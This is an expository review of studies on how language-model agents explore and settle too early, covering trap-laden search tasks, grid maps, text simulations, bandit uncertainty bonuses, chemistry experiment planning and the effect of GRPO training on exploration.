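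In TreeSearch, the agent starts at the root of a tree and can query any node next to one it already knows. The root leads to six gateways, each of which leads to five separate chains of nodes. Three of the gateways are traps. A trap gateway is worth 2, and values along its chains rise by 1 per step for six steps, then by 1 every four steps, reaching about 16 after some 40 steps. A good gateway is worth only 1, but values along its chains rise by 4 per step, reaching the maximum of 45 at the twelfth node.

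The simple rule for TreeSearch picks the next node with probability proportional to exp(v/4), where v is the value of the node's parent. After going straight down a trap chain to a value of 8, it continues down that chain 39% of the time and otherwise picks a node elsewhere. On a good chain that has reached 21, it continues 95% of the time.

In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions the setting meets. Eighty of the conditions are identical and depend on the same four switches, which affect nothing else. An agent can improve its score gradually on the other 40 conditions, but they make up only a third of the maximum score. Changing one of the four key switches doesn't affect the score unless the other three are already right. The simple rule tries random settings for the first half of its queries, then changes one switch at a time in the best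 setting so far. A random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four key switches right, so the chance that at least one of 24 random settings does is 79%.

Each score in the table is an average of at least 40 runs, with the number of queries in brackets. The GPT-5 row and the first GPT-5 mini row show runs with minimal reasoning.

| Player | HillSearch (36) | HillSearch (48) | TreeSearch (36) | TreeSearch (48) | TreeSearch (60) | MaxSatSearch (36) | MaxSatSearch (48) |
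|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

All ten model set-ups tested, including six not in the table, scored below the simple rule in every column. Reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini did worse with medium reasoning than with minimal reasoning every time, which is surprising because reasoning often helped in the bandit tasks.

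The same people designed the traps and the rules, which could make the comparison unfair, but the rules didn't need careful tuning. On HillSearch with 48 queries, the rule beat every model whether it spent half or all of its queries spreading out. The team also tried 50 random versions of each task, though only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model averaged 0.23, 0.66 and 0.42 on the three tasks, against 0.75, 0.92 and 0.77 for the rules. The rules' advantage over stronger models is less clear. In one extra version of MaxSatSearch with 36 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.83 against the rule's 0.74.

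In a typical failed run of HillSearch, Qwen2.5-7B spread out its first six queries and made the other 42 near hills it had already found, although the prompt had warned that the curve might have many peaks besides the highest one. The simple rule was still spreading out its searches at query 38. GPT-5 did much better than Qwen2.5-7B, with an average score of 0.72. A run that misses the narrow peak scores at most about 0.25, so GPT-5 must have found the peak in at least six runs out of ten.

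On MaxSatSearch, Qwen2.5-7B usually changed only a few switches at a time. In some runs it found a high-scoring setting and then submitted it repeatedly. This is a clear case of premature exploitation, because repeating a query can't gain anything under this scoring.

### One choice per run

A TreeSearch player could avoid the trap by using only 12 queries to look two nodes deep at all six gateways, because the second node is worth 5 on a good path and 3 on a trap path. The player could then reach the bottom of a good path in ten more queries.

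The models weren't given this structure. They had the shape of the tree and the rule in the prompt that neighbouring values differ by at most 4, so a long chain may reasonably have looked promising at first. But the gains on a trap chain nearly stop after seven queries. Continuing down it is hard to defend with 29 queries left and other gateways untried.

Judging by their scores, the models usually did carry on. With 36 queries, a blind player who picks a gateway at random and goes straight down from it reaches 45 half of the time and 15 the other half, for an average score of 0.67. The ten model set-ups scored between 0.53 and 0.75. JafariRaviz and colleagues also tested their own rule with its randomness set to zero, which makes it behave much like the blind player, and it did about as well as Qwen2.5-7B.

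Larger budgets didn't reliably improve the models' scores. GPT-5's score on HillSearch fell from 0.85 to 0.72 when it had 12 more queries, though chance may explain some of the drop. JafariRaviz and colleagues conclude that the models fall further behind the rules as the budget grows, but GPT-5 narrowed the gap on TreeSearch, where its score rose from 0.58 to 0.77 and the rule had almost no room to improve. That rise may not reflect better exploration. A trap chain has about 40 nodes, so an agent with 60 queries reaches the end of it and has to search elsewhere, with enough queries left to descend a good chain.

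### Why splitting the budget helps

JafariRaviz and colleagues then split the same budget into two, three or four separate runs and kept the best result. This improved the models' scores in most cases. A perfect searcher would gain nothing from it, because one long run can make all the same queries and also use early results to choose later queries. On TreeSearch with 48 queries, four runs of 12 raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.71 to 0.96 and GPT-5's from 0.63 to 0.94. The simple rule scored 0.96 in a single run.

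The blind player picks a gateway at random in each of four runs, and at least one of the four is good 15 times out of 16. Twelve queries per run are just enough to reach the bottom of a good chain, so its expected score is 0.95. With a total budget of 36, each run has only nine queries, which is too few to reach the bottom, and the expected score drops to 0.70. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71 with that budget, and GPT-5 scored 0.65. These models seem to make about one real choice between gateways per run, however long the run is, so splitting the budget into four runs gives them about four such choices.

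The team also derived a general condition. If q(x) is the chance of success with budget x, then p short runs beat one long run when

1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x).

If an agent succeeds 30% of the time with the full budget and 23% with a quarter of it, there is a 65% chance that at least one of four quarter-budget runs will succeed. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting the budget helps whenever success is rare enough and the chance of success grows as a power of the budget with an exponent below one. Agents that already have a high success rate gain less from splitting. On MaxSatSearch with 48 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.78 in one run and 0.76 when the queries were split across four.

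### What a summary adds

The second remedy was to delete the history at regular intervals and replace it with a hand-off note. JafariRaviz and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B. With 48 queries and the number of notes that worked best for each task, the model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch.

The model could have worked out everything in the notes from its own history, but the notes did more than shorten that history. The HillSearch note listed the gaps between the points already tried and included a question about whether the "previous agent" had got stuck on a local peak. The TreeSearch note listed the nodes available to query and included an instruction not to "blindly continue the last path". The improvement could come from the shorter context, the list of untried options or the plain advice to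 explore, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The list probably matters, since a list of untried candidates also reduced re-testing in the protein experiment by Karim and Keon.

### Wasted steps on a map without traps

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no attractive wrong answers. The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid and sees only which directions are open. Some cells contain items with meaningless names such as D7UX. Many items activate only if the agent visits them after activating certain other items, and the agent learns these dependencies when it finds an item. It succeeds if it activates the goal item within a budget of three steps per open cell.

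The team wanted to identify bad moves without deciding in advance which strategy was best. At each step, their program works out which destinations would be useful. An item is "ready" if the agent has found it and met its conditions but not yet gone back to activate it.

| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted step counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No item is ready | Unvisited cells next to visited ones | Exploration error |
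| The goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Other items are ready and no unvisited cells remain | Those items | Exploitation error |
| Other items are ready and unvisited cells remain | Either | Both |

A step is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. This test alone would miss an agent that paces up and down a corridor with unvisited cells at both ends, because every step brings it closer to one of them. The program therefore keeps a second tally, which starts again from zero whenever the agent enters a new cell or activates an item:

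S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, e counts every crossing of the same passage after the second, and n counts every visit to the same cell after the second. If there are several useful destinations, a step that raises S is also an error. Going down a dead end and back is not penalized, because even an efficient search of an unknown maze may have to cross each passage twice.

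Across 13 models, a straight line relating success to the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounts for 94.7% of the variation in success (R² = 0.947), compared with 0.6% for exploitation errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in every run, but in the second half of a run, Gemini kept visiting new cells on its way to the goal, while Opus mostly took known paths.

Exploration error and failure partly measure the same thing, so much of their correlation follows from the design. The agent can't reach the goal until it has found the items the goal depends on, and Park and colleagues write that the result fits the structure of the task. The step budget strengthens the correlation. An agent that uses up three steps per open cell can have used at most a third of them to enter new cells, so a failed run must include many moves through cells the agent has already visited, and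 the program will count some of those moves as errors.

The low figure for exploitation errors has a similar explanation, since an agent that finds few items has few opportunities to neglect one. In a small test on four maps, GPT-4.1 had an exploitation error rate of only 0.017 but succeeded in just 15% of runs. The correlation still suggests that agents did not usually fail by finding every item and then visiting them in the wrong order. Exploitation errors might predict success better on a small map with a long list of dependencies.

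The metric does not directly detect premature exploitation, because when an item is ready and unvisited cells remain, moving toward either is acceptable. Exploration errors are usually aimless movement, and an agent can make many of them without having settled on anything.

### Reminders and records

A single sentence of advice in the prompt changed how often GPT-4.1 succeeded on the map. It succeeded in 63% of runs without strategic advice, 80% when told to prioritise exploration, 50% when told to prioritise exploitation, and 72% when told to balance the two. The percentages correspond to 54 runs per prompt, so chance could only barely explain the increase from 63% to 80%, but the difference between 80% and 50% is too large to be chance.

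A better record helped more. Park and colleagues had the harness add a list of visited cells, reachable unvisited cells and items that were ready, all of which the agent could have worked out from earlier messages. The success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 51.9% to 88.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Exploration errors fell by more than 80% in both models, so their trouble was largely in keeping track of where they had not been.

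The evidence that errors fell is stronger than the evidence for how much they fell. Without the list, GPT-4.1's exploration error rate is 0.297 in this comparison but 0.123 in the comparison of prompts, although its success rate was 63% in both. Park and colleagues warn that the error rates depend on the path an agent happens to take, and advise against using them alone to rank models.

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) proposes measuring what an agent has learned instead of the steps it wastes. The method calculates the most that anyone could earn from what the agent has discovered so far. The gap between this amount and the true optimum is the exploration part of regret, and the gap between this amount and what the agent earns is the exploitation part. In one example, a regret of 12 consists of 3 for exploration and 9 for exploitation. The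 calculation is difficult in many tasks because it requires knowing the best use of every partial discovery. The three search tasks avoid this problem because only the best result counts.

### Counting what an agent discovers

Ye and colleagues removed the task. They put models into their three text simulations (the household, the science laboratory and the crafting game) and asked them to learn as much as possible in up to 100 steps. A model could stop once it judged it had explored enough.

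Exploration Checkpoint Coverage is the share of a list of checkpoints that the agent reaches. A program builds the list from the simulation's internal data. The list includes places to visit, objects to find and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. Another program checks the agent's record for matching text, so no person or language model has to judge the exploration.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the exploration was useful by giving the explorer's notes to a fixed model, Qwen3-4B, which then attempted tasks in the same surroundings. The table shows averages over the three simulations for models as released.

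| Explorer | Steps used | Coverage | Change in later task success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Some agents score low because they stop early, and others because they keep revisiting what they have already explored. In the household, GPT-4.1 stopped after 25 steps on average, leaving three-quarters of its budget unused, and covered about half of the checkpoints. In the laboratory, Llama 3.1 8B used 97.5 steps and covered 33.7%, while Claude Opus 4.5 used almost the same number and covered 89.3%. Llama had no steps left, so telling it to continue would not have helped.

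Not every task requires full coverage. Someone who needs a mug doesn't have to open every drawer in the house, and a model that stops at 50% may have learned enough for many tasks. The last column helps check this, and it suggests that the weaker models had learned too little, because their notes made later attempts slightly less successful than having no notes.

Ye and colleagues found the same effect when they limited exploration of the household to ten steps, using explorer models they had trained themselves. They attribute the harm to noisy or incomplete information, which seems plausible, since a partial inventory can send an agent to the wrong room. The losses in the table are small, though, and the test does not separate the effect of good exploration from that of good note-taking. Claude Opus 4.5 may have helped partly because it wrote clearer notes.

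### Stronger models and missing traps

When nothing misleads the agent, stronger models explore much better than weaker ones. The best models solved every map in the test by Park and colleagues, and Claude Opus 4.5 found most of what could be found in the simulations. The weaker models forgot where they had been, repeated themselves or stopped with budget left. A better record removed most of the difficulty for the two weaker models that received one in the map test.

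Traps make the ranking less regular. GPT-5 clearly beat Qwen2.5-7B on HillSearch and MaxSatSearch but did no better on TreeSearch, where the best early value leads the wrong way. Qwen3-4B, which is smaller still, scored 0.95 on TreeSearch with 60 queries and only 0.27 on HillSearch with 48. A model's performance seems to depend on whether its usual way of searching suits the task, since a general tendency to settle early would not produce this pattern on its own.

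The newest model JafariRaviz and colleagues tested was GPT-5, with reasoning at its minimum. The models that solved every map were more recent, so the GPT-5 result doesn't show that traps still mislead the strongest models. Newer models can still do worse than a simple rule when they reason little, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in the protein experiment, but the difficulty there was noisy measurements, not a deliberate trap.

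Search can also fail in ordinary tasks with no planted trap. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can find the item that someone refers to in conversation. In 70% to 92% of the stronger models' failures, the agent never came across the right item. When these models did come across it, they chose correctly in 87% to 91% of cases. Several agents found little more after their first few tool calls, either because they stopped looking or because they did not rephrase their searches. Only the first is premature exploitation. Gemini 3 Flash searched most broadly and did best overall. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, made far fewer tool calls and was slightly less accurate. That would be sensible if each call were expensive, but premature exploitation if calls were nearly free.

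## What a missing uncertainty bonus explains

The bandit experiments suggest a simple explanation for much of the poor searching described so far:

1. Agents built on language models lack an effective uncertainty bonus.
2. Without one, the options they know little about stay untried.
3. Larger tasks also contain unfamiliar options that are worth trying, so agents settle too early there for the same reason.

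If agents exploit too early because they lack an uncertainty bonus, the remedy is to give them one or a tool that calculates it. But the argument combines findings from separate experiments, and each step needs its own evidence.

Only some models lack an uncertainty bonus in bandit tasks. Models that answered directly had almost no bonus in the game with two machines, but reasoning usually raised it to the human level or higher.

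A missing bonus also matters less when there are few options, because noise can take its place. In the earlier example, a player with a β of 0.2 and no bonus still chose the uncertain option 27% of the time, so that option would not go untried for long. Noise helps much less when an agent has fifty tries and thousands of options. The explanation should therefore work best in tasks with many options, which is also where it most needs testing.

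### Choosing among thousands of experiments

The most direct test is *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, in which Akke, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 plan laboratory experiments. A program looked up the result of each proposed experiment in one of seven datasets of existing measurements. The datasets range in size from 301 to 159,129 candidates. One covers a chemical reaction with 1,728 possible recipes, each a combination of ligand, base, solvent, concentration and temperature. A model had ten rounds and between 30 and 100 experiments in total.

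The prompts came in three versions. One gave the ingredients' real names. Another replaced most names with generic labels but kept chemical properties where available. The "blind" version hid all the chemistry by using unrelated categories such as cars, animals and trees.

To describe the choices, Akke and colleagues adapted Gershman's analysis of two-armed bandits. The probability of choosing candidate x is proportional to

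exp{V·μ(x) + U·σ(x)}.

A Gaussian process fitted to the results so far gives the predicted result μ and its uncertainty σ, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. V measures how strongly choices favor a higher μ, and U measures how strongly they favor a higher σ. In the earlier notation, V corresponds to β and U to βφ, so an agent without an uncertainty bonus should have a U of about zero.

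The models' U was far below zero. With blind prompts and reasoning on, V was about 2.3 and U was about −2.8. If two candidates had the same predicted result but one was more uncertain by one standard deviation, the models would choose the more uncertain one about a sixteenth as often as the other.

The team ran six algorithms on the same datasets. The reasoning models avoided uncertainty more than any of the algorithms that predict results, including a purely greedy one. Their choices were closer to those of directed evolution, which takes the best candidate so far and changes one component at random. The ranking barely changed when the team varied the Gaussian process's settings. Reasoning had helped in the two-machine game, but here it did not help and moved the models' proposals even closer to past experiments.

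A model that does not take uncertainty into account would still get a negative U if it formed each proposal by editing an experiment from the list in its prompt. Its proposals would resemble past experiments, and the Gaussian process is least uncertain about the results of such candidates. A negative U therefore does not necessarily show that a model avoids uncertainty. The fitted φ in bandit tasks is ambiguous in the same way when the formula has no habit term.

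Akke and colleagues argue that this is what happens and call it *context-stickiness*, a tendency to propose candidates close to those already in the context. Their formula has no term for closeness to past experiments, so the fit alone cannot distinguish context-stickiness from a missing uncertainty bonus.

### Planning to explore

A second language model, used as a judge, found mentions of exploration in 92% of the models' written reasoning traces and classed about 40% of the hypotheses in them as exploratory. It also scored each trace from 0 to 1 for how strongly the reasoning was directed at exploring.

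These scores had no detectable correlation with the novelty or rarity of the experiments the models then chose. Novelty is the share of components that differ from the most similar past experiment, and rarity is higher for components that have seldom appeared. The scores correlated weakly and positively with the number of components appearing for the first time. Noise in the scores is unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship, because three judge models agreed fairly well.

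Yet the models did act on their plans, since 94% of the exploratory hypotheses mentioned at least one component that appeared in the next batch. One inference that would reconcile these findings is that the models tried new components inside old recipes. To test a new ligand, for example, a model can put it in the best recipe so far and keep the same base, solvent, concentration and temperature. This carries out the plan but leaves four of the five components unchanged.

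Changing one thing at a time makes the result easy to interpret, but it can miss a ligand that works well only in a different solvent.

Telling the models to explore made little difference. When an added instruction told them to consider every candidate and think about reducing uncertainty for later rounds, novelty, rarity and the number of new components did not change detectably. In the blind version, U rose slightly, which would raise the relative chance of choosing the more uncertain candidate from about a sixteenth to a thirteenth. The team tried only one wording, and instructions to explore had larger effects in some of the bandit and map tasks described earlier. This may be because a model with five buttons can obey by pressing a different one, while a model with 1,728 recipes has to work out which experiments would be informative.

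### Calculating a bonus without using it

A model can also calculate an uncertainty bonus correctly and then ignore it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized open models. They asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every arm's score and choose accordingly, in 64 games of 50 rounds.

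The model's calculations identified the right arm in 87% of cases. When they did, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time; 58% of the time, it chose the highest-scoring arm it had already tried, even though its calculations favored an untried one. Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

The word "effective" matters in the argument because the bonus appeared in the model's written reasoning but often did not determine its choice. Supplying the right number may therefore not be enough.

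Without the UCB instructions, the models left many arms untried. In games with ten arms, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. They tried few new arms after the first ten rounds. When Schmied and colleagues had every arm tried once at the start, the largest model did almost as well as UCB, so most of its shortfall in this game came from not trying every arm.

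However, leaving arms untried was not always a mistake. With 20 arms, the two larger models tried at most 45% of them but still had lower regret after 50 rounds than UCB, which needs 20 rounds to try every arm once. Schmied and colleagues attribute the lower regret to the small number of rounds. A player with only 50 rounds should take that limit into account, so exploring less than UCB was not premature exploitation here.

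The team also found a *frequency bias*, a tendency to repeat the action that appears most often in the context, even if its reward is low. They wrote game histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times more. With many repetitions, the smallest model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time. The largest did so 14% of the time and mostly chose the action with the best reward so far.

A missing uncertainty bonus does not explain this bias, though adding a bonus might outweigh it. An agent without a bonus still prefers high rewards, whereas the smallest model copied an action regardless of its reward. Context-stickiness differs from both because it draws a model towards new candidates that resemble old ones. It appeared in all five of the much larger models that Akke and colleagues tested, while frequency bias had mostly disappeared in the largest Gemma model.

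### Hiding the list of past experiments

Akke and colleagues compared two kinds of agent to find out whether the list of past experiments caused the narrow search. Both had a tool that fitted a statistical model to all the results so far and ranked candidates by UCB, by a similar rule called expected improvement, or by predicted value alone. Only one kind saw the list of past experiments in its prompt.

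The tool alone moved the agents' U about halfway from the reasoning models' value to that of the uncertainty-seeking algorithms. Hiding the list as well brought U into the range of Thompson sampling. For GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 with blind prompts, the midpoints of the reported intervals imply that an agent choosing between two equally promising candidates would pick the more uncertain one about a sixth as often as the other with the list, and about two-fifths as often without it.

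The agents without the list could also no longer tell the tool to include or exclude particular ingredients. The team tested the two changes separately on these two models and found that hiding the list accounted for most of the effect.

A missing uncertainty bonus does not explain this result. If the models simply gave no weight to uncertainty, hiding the list should have made little difference, because both agents could get the same rankings from the tool. Seeing the list seems to have led the models to propose experiments closer to past ones.

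Akke and colleagues suggest that hiding the list of past results restored the models' own ability to explore, but this is less certain. An agent that cannot see past results has little besides the tool's ranking to guide its choices, so they should resemble the tool's. The team points out that the models' intentions to explore matched their actual choices better once the list was hidden. But an agent that intended to explore could now do so by asking the tool for more uncertain candidates, which would produce the same improvement.

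Broader search also did not clearly improve results. Hiding the list changed the score by −0.06 to +0.02 with real names and by −0.02 to +0.05 with blind prompts, on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the best algorithm for each dataset. The change tended to be more favourable on datasets where UCB beat directed evolution, but seven datasets are too few to confirm this. On two datasets, models given real names beat the best algorithm.

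Context-stickiness therefore counts as under-exploration by the standard of these algorithms. It is premature exploitation only where a broader search would have found something better, and the average scores do not show that it would have.

### Prior knowledge or recent results

Two other causes could make an agent settle early. Ye and colleagues blame prior knowledge, which leads an agent to follow a familiar plan without examining its surroundings or paying enough attention to what it has just seen. Akke and colleagues instead say that models react too strongly to the data in their context, including what the agent has just seen.

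Ye and colleagues show that many agents explore poorly, but their results don't establish that prior knowledge is the reason. The agents explored little even when they had no task, and so no obvious plan to rush into. Forgetting or stopping early could also explain this.

The experiment by Austin and colleagues is better evidence for the effect of prior knowledge, because they changed only the names of the arms. Besides rank labels such as "Highest", they tried names that were merely pleasant or unpleasant, such as "Phenomenal" and "Repulsive". In the plain bandit game, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.09 when the best arm had the pleasant name and 0.29 when the worst arm did.

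Chemical names had a similar effect on GPT-5.4. In the reaction with 1,728 recipes, the best ligand is CgMe-PPh, but the best-known ligand for this kind of reaction is X-Phos. Akke and colleagues found 435 mentions of X-Phos in two large collections of training text and none of CgMe-PPh.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4's choices that used CgMe-PPh |
|---|---|
| Real names | 5.6% |
| Generic labels with chemical properties | 22.3% |
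| Blind | 48.5% |

GPT-5.4 sometimes described CgMe-PPh as a potentially valuable target for exploration but then did not choose it. Qwen3.5 showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and the other three models did not show it.

Prior knowledge can also make early commitment the right choice. When the models saw the real names in an eighth dataset, each proposed one of the top three candidates, out of about 190, in the first round. The team left this dataset out of the main results because the models had apparently memorized the answers.

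The claim that models overreact to new data rests on tests of how their beliefs change. The judge model read each reasoning trace and estimated the probability that the tested model assigned to each ingredient being part of the best recipe. The tests use the fact that a rational agent cannot predict which way its beliefs will move, because if it could, it would have changed them already.

Suppose two ligands are equally likely to be the better one, and a test identifies the better one 70% of the time. The first test favours ligand A. A rational agent gives A a 70% chance, and its belief will still average 70% after a second test. An agent that treats the test as 90% reliable gives A a 90% chance, but its belief will fall to 78% on average after the second test, because that test contradicts the first more often than the agent expects. Strong beliefs that tend to weaken are therefore a sign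 of overreaction, whereas a tendency to strengthen suggests that the agent is clinging to its earlier view.

Random errors in measuring beliefs can also look like overreaction, because a reading that is too high by chance usually precedes a lower one. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and checked the correction on a simulated rational agent. They still found overreaction with every version of the prompt and in every round. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones.

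This evidence is weaker than the evidence for context-stickiness. The correction removes random errors but not systematic exaggeration, and the estimated beliefs were overconfident. The team could not tell whether the overconfidence came from the judge or the models. If the judge exaggerated, even a rational model could appear to overreact.

The team got the same result when they inferred beliefs from the models' choices. But a model's choices can also change from round to round because it is exploring. The belief tests also covered only models that were given the list of past experiments, so they cannot show whether hiding the list reduces overreaction.

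Context-stickiness does not seem to depend on chemical knowledge. The models stayed almost as close to past experiments when blind prompts hid the chemistry. Their proposals scored about 0.30 lower on novelty than random choices when the prompts used real names and 0.28 lower when the prompts were blind, on a scale where 1 means that every component differs.

Prior knowledge probably influences where a search begins, and recent results probably keep it there. This is an inference that repeated runs could help test. If an agent favours the same option in most runs whatever the early results, as GPT-5.4 did with X-Phos, prior knowledge is the likelier cause. Recent results are likelier if the agent settles on different options depending on how the early trials turn out. Renaming the options should help only when prior knowledge is the cause.

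### When records help

Past results in the context may narrow an agent's search, but the evidence conflicts on whether the agent does better without them. This is partly because "removing the history" has meant different things.

| Experiment | What the agent lost | What it could still use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akke and colleagues | The list of past experiments | A tool fitted to all past results | Broader search, no clear change in scores |
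| JafariRaviz and colleagues | The full record of queries, at intervals | A summary of the search so far | Higher scores for one small model |
| Li and colleagues | Everything from earlier attempts | Nothing from earlier attempts | Lower average scores |

Li and colleagues tested several kinds of memory on Learn2Play Bench, a set of games with hidden rules, using Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini. Across the three models and all attempts, agents averaged 44.5 with full records of earlier attempts in the prompt and 33.0 with no memory of them. EvoTest and Reflexion, two methods that condense experience, averaged 43.7 and 41.2, but Reflexion had a higher peak score than full records, 60.0 to 57.6.

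The findings are compatible if what matters is the form in which an agent receives its past results. Akke and colleagues used a tool that gave the agent the information from past experiments without showing it the experiments. JafariRaviz and colleagues replaced the record with notes, which in two of their three tasks pointed to what the agent had not yet tried. In Learn2Play Bench, an agent that lost its records also lost the information in them.

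The tasks also differ in that repeating most of a successful plan often makes sense in a game, whereas the chemistry models could never gain anything by repeating an experiment.

A harness could keep full records outside the prompt, let the agent look them up and show it a list of untried options. If the explanation above is right, this should preserve the benefits of memory without narrowing the search. The experiments described here did not test that combination, though one result gives the idea some support. Kimi K3's average peak was higher in OpenCode, where the model decides when to review earlier feedback, than with full records in every prompt (68.5 against 63.3). But OpenCode also differs in other ways, such as letting the model run calculations.

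### What a bonus cannot supply

The bandit explanation works best for larger tasks that still resemble a bandit, with a known list of options and a separate value for each. Many agent tasks lack this structure, and even a perfect uncertainty bonus would not remove all of their difficulties.

An uncertainty bonus, however large, cannot lead an agent to choose an option it has not thought of, because the choice formulas used here give probabilities only to options on a list. An engineer looking for a fault, for example, must first think of possible causes. A model can also overlook an option in its prompt. In 20% of its campaigns with real names, GPT-5.4 never mentioned CgMe-PPh, although the prompt listed it.

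Another difficulty is choosing tests that distinguish between hypotheses. Suppose a player knows that a key must match either a box's colour or the number of shapes on it, but not which. The box is red and has three shapes. A red key with the number 3 should open it under either rule, so the player learns nothing about which rule is right from trying it. Trying a blue key with the number 3 would settle the question. If the player has tried neither key, a bonus based on the number of tries is the same for both, so it wouldn't favour the blue one.

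*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that agents should choose tests in this second way. An agent studying a new material, for example, should keep several hypotheses, predict the outcome of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, and run the most informative one. In open-ended research, an agent should also choose which questions to ask.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* also describes how a poorly designed bonus can backfire. An agent rewarded for every surprising observation may keep watching a source of pure noise, such as television static, because noise never becomes predictable. Rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions avoids this. The paper is a position paper, so it supports these proposals with arguments rather than new experiments.

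In Poisoner, a game in Learn2Play Bench, the player serves dishes to a king and has to work out his tastes from what he accepts. In one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five attempts, although the king had rejected some of those dishes. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes, concluded that sourness did not matter, ruled out temperature in the same way, and then tested saltiness. A bonus for neglected menu positions would have made GPT-5 Mini's choices more varied, but it would not have led the model to compare flavours and test hypotheses about the king's tastes.

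One could argue that the bonus should apply to uncertainty about rules instead of individual options. OPINE-World similarly directed an agent towards rarely tested combinations of action and object. This is a reasonable design, but it extends the original explanation beyond what the bandit experiments measured, which was how people and models respond to uncertainty about single options. A low φ there is weak evidence about how well a model would choose experiments to test a rule.

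Planning ahead is a separate problem. In Haunted Inn, another of the Learn2Play games, the player assigns guests to rooms under hidden rules about who can stay where. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had discovered the relevant rules, but it gave each guest whatever room was acceptable at the time and had no safe room left for the last one. It had enough information but needed to consider what each assignment would rule out later. In the next attempt, it kept some rooms free.

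The game Little Alchemy 2 provides the clearest evidence that a missing uncertainty bonus does not explain every case of premature exploitation. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the models without long reasoning favoured rarely used elements but largely ignored which ones would open up further combinations, and they discovered fewer elements than people did. A larger uncertainty bonus would only have strengthened their existing preference for rarely used elements.

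An agent may also find something valuable and not use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in environments that contained a solution to the agent's task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in 37–50% of cases. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

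Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to respond to unexpected information. Some agents may instead have had a good reason not to run a command that reveals the answer, since doing so could look like cheating. In either case, an uncertainty bonus would have helped little, because the agents had already found the solution.

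## What training does to exploration

Most of the agents discussed so far used models as their developers had released them. Further training can make a model explore less. Its runs of the same task can become more alike, which leaves the training program fewer alternatives to learn from. The agent can also try fewer options within a single run. These two changes often occur together, but an agent whose runs are similar can still explore well within each one, since a rule such as UCB1 explores well with almost no randomness.

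### Reinforcing what the model already tries

Many of these experiments use group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. In the version that Ye and colleagues use, each training step works like this:

1. The program gives the model the same task eight times. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the eight runs differ.
2. The program scores each run, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
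3. It compares each score with the rest of the group by calculating an advantage, A = (R − mean) / (standard deviation + ε), where R is the run's score and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of runs with a positive advantage more likely and the text of runs with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.

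Suppose the task is to find a mug. In seven of the eight runs the agent searches the countertops, and three of those succeed. In the eighth it searches the drawers and fails. The mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each success has an advantage of about 1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The advantages of the seven countertop runs add up to 0.77, so on balance the update makes searching the countertops more likely and searching the drawers less likely. If drawers are in fact the better place to look, the drawer plan would become more likely on average over many groups. But the hot-stove effect occurs in training too, because early bad luck makes the drawer plan rarer and gives it fewer chances to recover.

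Now suppose that searching the bedroom would always work, but the model does so only once in a thousand runs. A group of eight runs has a 0.8% chance of including one that searches the bedroom. Without such a run, the bedroom plan gets no score and no advantage, so the update doesn't directly reinforce it. Its probability will probably fall as other plans are reinforced, because the probabilities of all plans must add up to one. Any increase would have to come from training on other tasks, which changes the same parameters.

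Longer training helps with rare plans but not with extremely rare ones. Ye and colleagues used 128 runs per step for up to 300 steps, or at most 38,400 runs. Over that many runs, a plan with a constant one-in-a-thousand chance per run would appear about 38 times, while one with a one-in-a-million chance would most likely never appear.

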